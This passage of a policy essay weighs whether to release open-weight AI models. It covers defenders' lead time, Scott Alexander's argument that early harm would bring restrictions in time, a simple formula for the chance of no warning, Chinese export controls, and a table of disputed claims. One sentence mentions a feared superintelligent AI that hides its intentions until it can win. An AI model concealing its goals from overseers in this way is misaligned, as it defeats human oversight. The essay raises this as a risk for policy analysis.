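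Even in cyber, defenders may do better if they get a capability first. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can use that time to fix weaknesses before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. A release that advanced the open frontier by two months would shorten the gap, which AISI estimates at 4 to 7 months, to between 2 and 5 months. Anthropic deliberately used the gap when it kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work.

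Giving a few organisations early access to a closed model works well when they can protect everyone else. If a browser maker uses that access to repair a flaw, all its users are safer once they update. Early access helps less when defenders have to protect their own systems, as with a hospital that has old equipment or a small company that nobody selected. An open model may be the only strong one they can get. How much defenders gain from a more capable open model therefore depends on how many of them the closed developers leave out, and on whether those left out can put the model to use faster than criminals can.

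### Whether early harm would bring restrictions in time

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander argues that opponents of open weights should wait. He expects open models to cause some harm, but thinks governments hate preparing for disasters and react strongly, even excessively, once one has begun, so campaigning for restrictions in advance uses up a lot of political goodwill. He would campaign early only where the first warning would come too late, as he fears it would with a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win.

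Criminal hacking doesn't meet that condition. Alexander expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage, after which people will panic and ban open weights, long before the internet collapses. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, more cautiously. Past attackers have mostly been incompetent, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and an attack that kills two people instead of one would be enough to prompt a ban.

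He also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody might attempt one between the first small improvement and the last large one. The world would then get no small warning. A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the frequency of attempts. If attempts happen at random at an average rate of r a year, and the dangerous interval lasts T years, then

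chance of no warning = e^(−r × T)

If the interval is two years, the chance is 14% with one attempt a year and 61% with one attempt every four years. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people. The second reply works only if damage from hacking would lead governments to restrict models because of their biological abilities too, or to restrict open weights altogether.

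His argument is about whether activists should seek a ban, and it helps much less with a developer's decision about whether to publish. A ban stops later releases but cannot recall a model people have already downloaded. Suppose the best open model scores 100, a safe developer publishes one that scores 110, and a rival would have reached 110 in four months. Two months later, an attack leads governments to stop all open releases. The open frontier would have stayed at 100 without the safe model, but attackers now have a model that scores 110 for as long as the ban lasts. The more confident a developer is that restrictions will arrive before a rival matches its model, the less it can assume that its release only makes that capability available a few months early.

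Events in China give Alexander's forecast some support. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the export registration that began on 16 October 2026 is an interim step towards controls on 40 technologies, many of them in AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, says the draft thresholds include two trillion parameters and a top-ten place worldwide on relevant leaderboards.

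Chinese developers began limiting their open releases before the proposed export ban was final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before publishing it in November, and that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models would soon be capable enough in cyber, and then in biology, to do real harm.

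So some restrictions did arrive before a catastrophe, but it is less clear that early harm caused them. One analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets that it does not want to export. The VAPOR PANDA campaign began a day after the announcement, so it cannot have been the reason, although ARTEX attacks had been going on since August. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Washington had decided against a ban and in mid-October was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what public bodies can buy.

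### Which quantity each side disputes

People who disagree about open weights often dispute different parts of the rule, and evidence about one part does not settle a disagreement about another.

| Claim | Quantity | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign open models will stay available whatever American developers do (Wilson Center) | A | What Chinese companies publish under the new export rules |
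| Skills, materials and screening limit biological attacks more than text does (Wilson Center) | h | A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models |
| Biology favors attackers (Anthropic) | h | Tests of retrained models, and the speed of vaccine production |
| Early harm will bring restrictions in time (Astral Codex Ten) | h, and A if a ban stops rivals | How governments respond to the first serious incidents |
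| Defenders need equally capable models (Microsoft) | v | Cases in which older open models and vetted closed access were not enough |
| Open weights help safety research (Greenblatt) | v | Research that needed the newest and largest open models |

The Wilson Center's claim about foreign models concerns only A, not whether the capability is dangerous, and it is strongest for a release that leads by very little. The center's claim about skills and materials concerns h, and could be true even if the safe model were two years ahead.

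Some disagreements about v concern what people value, and testing cannot settle those. AI Frontiers warns that users who can only rent the best models will depend on a handful of companies for tools they need at work. It compares this to feudalism, and Alexander makes a similar comparison. Two people could agree on every forecast of deaths and damage and still disagree about how much risk to accept for independence from those companies. A single release also adds only a little independence, since users stay independent only if developers keep publishing models close to the frontier.

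AI Frontiers also argues that governments should restrict open models only when they have confident evidence of serious harm. This is a rule for using state power when h is unknown. A developer that withholds its own model restricts nobody else, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Greenblatt thinks a company that publishes a model with a real chance of being this dangerous imposes the risk on everyone else, unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision.
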